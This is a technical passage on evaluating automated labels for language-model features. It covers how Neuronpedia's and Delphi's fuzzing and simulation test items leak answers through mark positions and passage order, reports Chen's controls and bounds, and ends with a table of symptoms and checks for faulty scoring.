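### Test items that give the answer away

A judge can sometimes answer correctly without using the label, because the way the test items were built reveals which ones are active. The correct label and the near miss could then both get high scores. In an October 2026 preprint, Chen looked for such clues in the fuzzing items that Neuronpedia stores for GPT-2 small, using 500 randomly chosen features and 1,001 scoring runs.

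Each activating item is a 17-token window that Neuronpedia cut around the feature's strongest activation, so the peak is on the centre token in 91.3% of them. Because fuzzing marks the active tokens, the centre token is almost always marked in activating windows and almost never in inactive ones. Chen tested a rule that ignores the label and the text and answers yes whenever the centre token is marked. It reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had scored the same items.

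The stored runs do not record which tokens Neuronpedia marked, so Chen rebuilt the marks from the scoring software's code and had to infer which version Neuronpedia had used. A wrong guess would affect where the marks fall in inactive windows. If those marks fell at random, they would land on the centre about a fifth of the time, and the rule would score 0.880. It would then beat the language models on 523 of the 1,001 runs, which is not clearly more than half.

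The number of marks gives stronger evidence, because it doesn't depend on where they fall. Inactive windows averaged 3.6 marks and activating windows averaged 1.9, and a rule based only on the number of marks scored 0.969.

Other software has different clues. The current version of Delphi always marks the same position in inactive windows, and a rule based on that position scored 0.978 on items that Chen built with Delphi's code. Delphi also uses the same random seed to choose examples for writing labels and for testing them, so the labelling model had already seen 10 of the 50 test examples for every feature. SAEBench shows its passages without marks, so rules based on marks cannot apply to it.

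Chen also derives a limit for any rule $g$ that reads only the marks. If $P_+$ and $P_-$ are the distributions of marks in activating and inactive items, its balanced accuracy satisfies

$$\text{BA}(g) \le \frac{1}{2}\big(1 + \text{TV}(P_+, P_-)\big)$$

TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions assign to the same set of mark patterns. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. A score of 0.969 requires a distance of at least 0.938.

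One remedy is to give each inactive item the mark positions of a randomly chosen activating item. This makes the distance 0, so no rule of this kind can beat chance. Chen derived this remedy but did not build the items. Marks placed this way would rarely land on deciding tokens, so a near-miss test would also need passages chosen so that they do.

### Passage-level clues in simulation

Simulation uses no marks, but top-and-random sampling can still reveal which passages activate the neuron most. OpenAI's files list each neuron's five most strongly activating passages first. On 400 neurons from GPT-2 XL, a rule that predicted activity throughout those five passages and none elsewhere had an average correlation of 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulations. Chen chose this rule after seeing the data, and GPT-4 never saw the order of the passages, so the result isn't evidence that GPT-4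 relied on this information. But it shows that a scorer can get a fairly high correlation without predicting which tokens in a passage are active.

To measure this effect, Chen splits the correlation into two terms:

$$r = r_w\sqrt{(1-u)(1-v)} + r_b\sqrt{uv}$$

Here $r_w$ is the correlation within passages and $r_b$ is the correlation between passage averages. The share of variance between passages is $u$ for the real activations and $v$ for the predictions.

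The split is useful for near misses that name the wrong token. The correct label for a "don't stop" feature predicts activity on "stop", while the near miss predicts it on "don't". If every activating passage contains the phrase once, both labels give the same passage averages, so only the first term can distinguish them, not the second.

### Whether the clues changed the rankings

Chen found no sign that the language models relied on the centre mark. Each of three scorers judged 16 items on which the centre rule gave the wrong answer. They accepted 9 or 10 of the 11 activating windows whose centre was unmarked and rejected all 5 inactive windows whose centre was marked, but 16 items are too few to settle the question. The scorers may have made some use of the count, since their accuracy tended to be higher on features where counting marks worked well, with rank correlations of about 0.3.

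In a preregistered test, Chen checked whether the position clue changes which features score highest. He scored 49 features by simulation with Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answer options. Each feature was scored on the stored windows and on natural windows, which are 64-token pieces of web text cut so that the peak falls at a random position. The average score was 0.478 on the stored windows and 0.331 on the natural ones, but the two rankings were similar, with a rank correlation of 0.732. The stored-window scores correlated less closely with the centre rule's scores, at 0.512.

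The study therefore did not show that the clues reorder features. It covered only one scorer and one autoencoder, so it could also have missed a partial reordering. On simulated rankings, the test consistently detected harm only when the position clue made up at least 70% of the mixture.

A near-miss test has to choose between labels for a single feature, and the evidence for that is weaker still. Chen scored 105 existing labels for the 49 features, and the same label came first on both kinds of window for 36 features. But when the windows of one kind were split into two halves, the halves gave different best labels for 25% to 31% of the features. With about ten natural windows per feature, Jev could not choose between labels reliably, whatever clues the windows contained.

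The clues are a clearer problem for a judge trained on such items. Chen trained a small model to predict activations from Neuronpedia's windows and labels, and it scored 0.526 on features held out of training. The same model trained without labels scored 0.438. On natural windows, the model trained with labels fell to 0.193, so much of its success had depended on how Neuronpedia built the windows.

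### Shuffled labels

Shuffling the labels lowered Jev's score on the natural windows from 0.331 to 0.013, and the best rule that predicted the same position for every feature scored 0.015. With the real labels, 0.285 of Jev's score came from predicting activations within passages and 0.045 came from differences between passages.

Chen proposes counting a score as evidence about a label only if it passes two controls. The score must beat that of the best rule that ignores the label, and it must fall to that rule's score or lower when the labels are shuffled.

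Passing both controls shows that the score depends on the label, but not that it can separate a slightly wrong label from the right one. In the original Cyrillic test, a shuffled label such as "sentences about dogs" fits none of the active tokens. If almost no inactive tokens fit it either, the judge accepts about 2% of each group, and balanced accuracy is 0.50. The correct label scores 0.440 higher than this and "non-Latin script" scores 0.436 higher, so the broad label gets 99% of the correct label's margin over a shuffled one. Jev's 49 real labels could all be slightly too broad and still score far above shuffled ones.

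### When the supposed ground truth is wrong

The last step of the replacement procedure also checks the known feature. With the exact rule, the full dataset and F1, the correct label for an on-off feature should score 1. If it scores much lower, or a near-miss label scores higher, the correct label does not fit the recorded activations and the scorer is not the cause. It makes sense to run this check first because it needs no judge.

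The reference label may be wrong. When Li and colleagues traced apparent errors to poor reference labels, they separated labels that were partly wrong about the activating text from those that were completely wrong. Partly wrong labels are more likely to go unnoticed when used as ground truth, because they can look like correct labels with one detail missing.

The recorded activations can be wrong too. Chen recomputed the activations for Neuronpedia's windows and at first left out the marker that opens every text. The median correlation with Neuronpedia's values was 0.082 without the marker and 0.978 with it. GPT-2 produces unusually large internal values at the first position of a text. Without the marker, the first real word took that position and received a median of 84% of the autoencoder's total activation. A correct label scored on such data would look wrong on almost every feature.

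### Symptoms and checks

| Symptom | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| With the exact rule, full dataset and F1, the correct label scores well below 1 or loses | The supposed ground truth is wrong | Test the label on new strings and recompute the activations |
| The exact rule gives a tie on the sample but not on the full dataset | Too few deciding inputs | Add inputs on which the labels disagree |
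| The exact rule's predictions differ on many inputs, but the scores barely do | The formula | Recompute the scores with F1 or correlation |
| The exact rule separates the labels, but the judge does not | The judge | Read its answers on the deciding inputs, then try another wording or judge |
| Correct, near-miss and shuffled labels all score well | The test items give the answer away | Score a rule that reads only positions and marks |
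| Different draws favour different labels | Too few test inputs | Repeat with fresh, larger samples |
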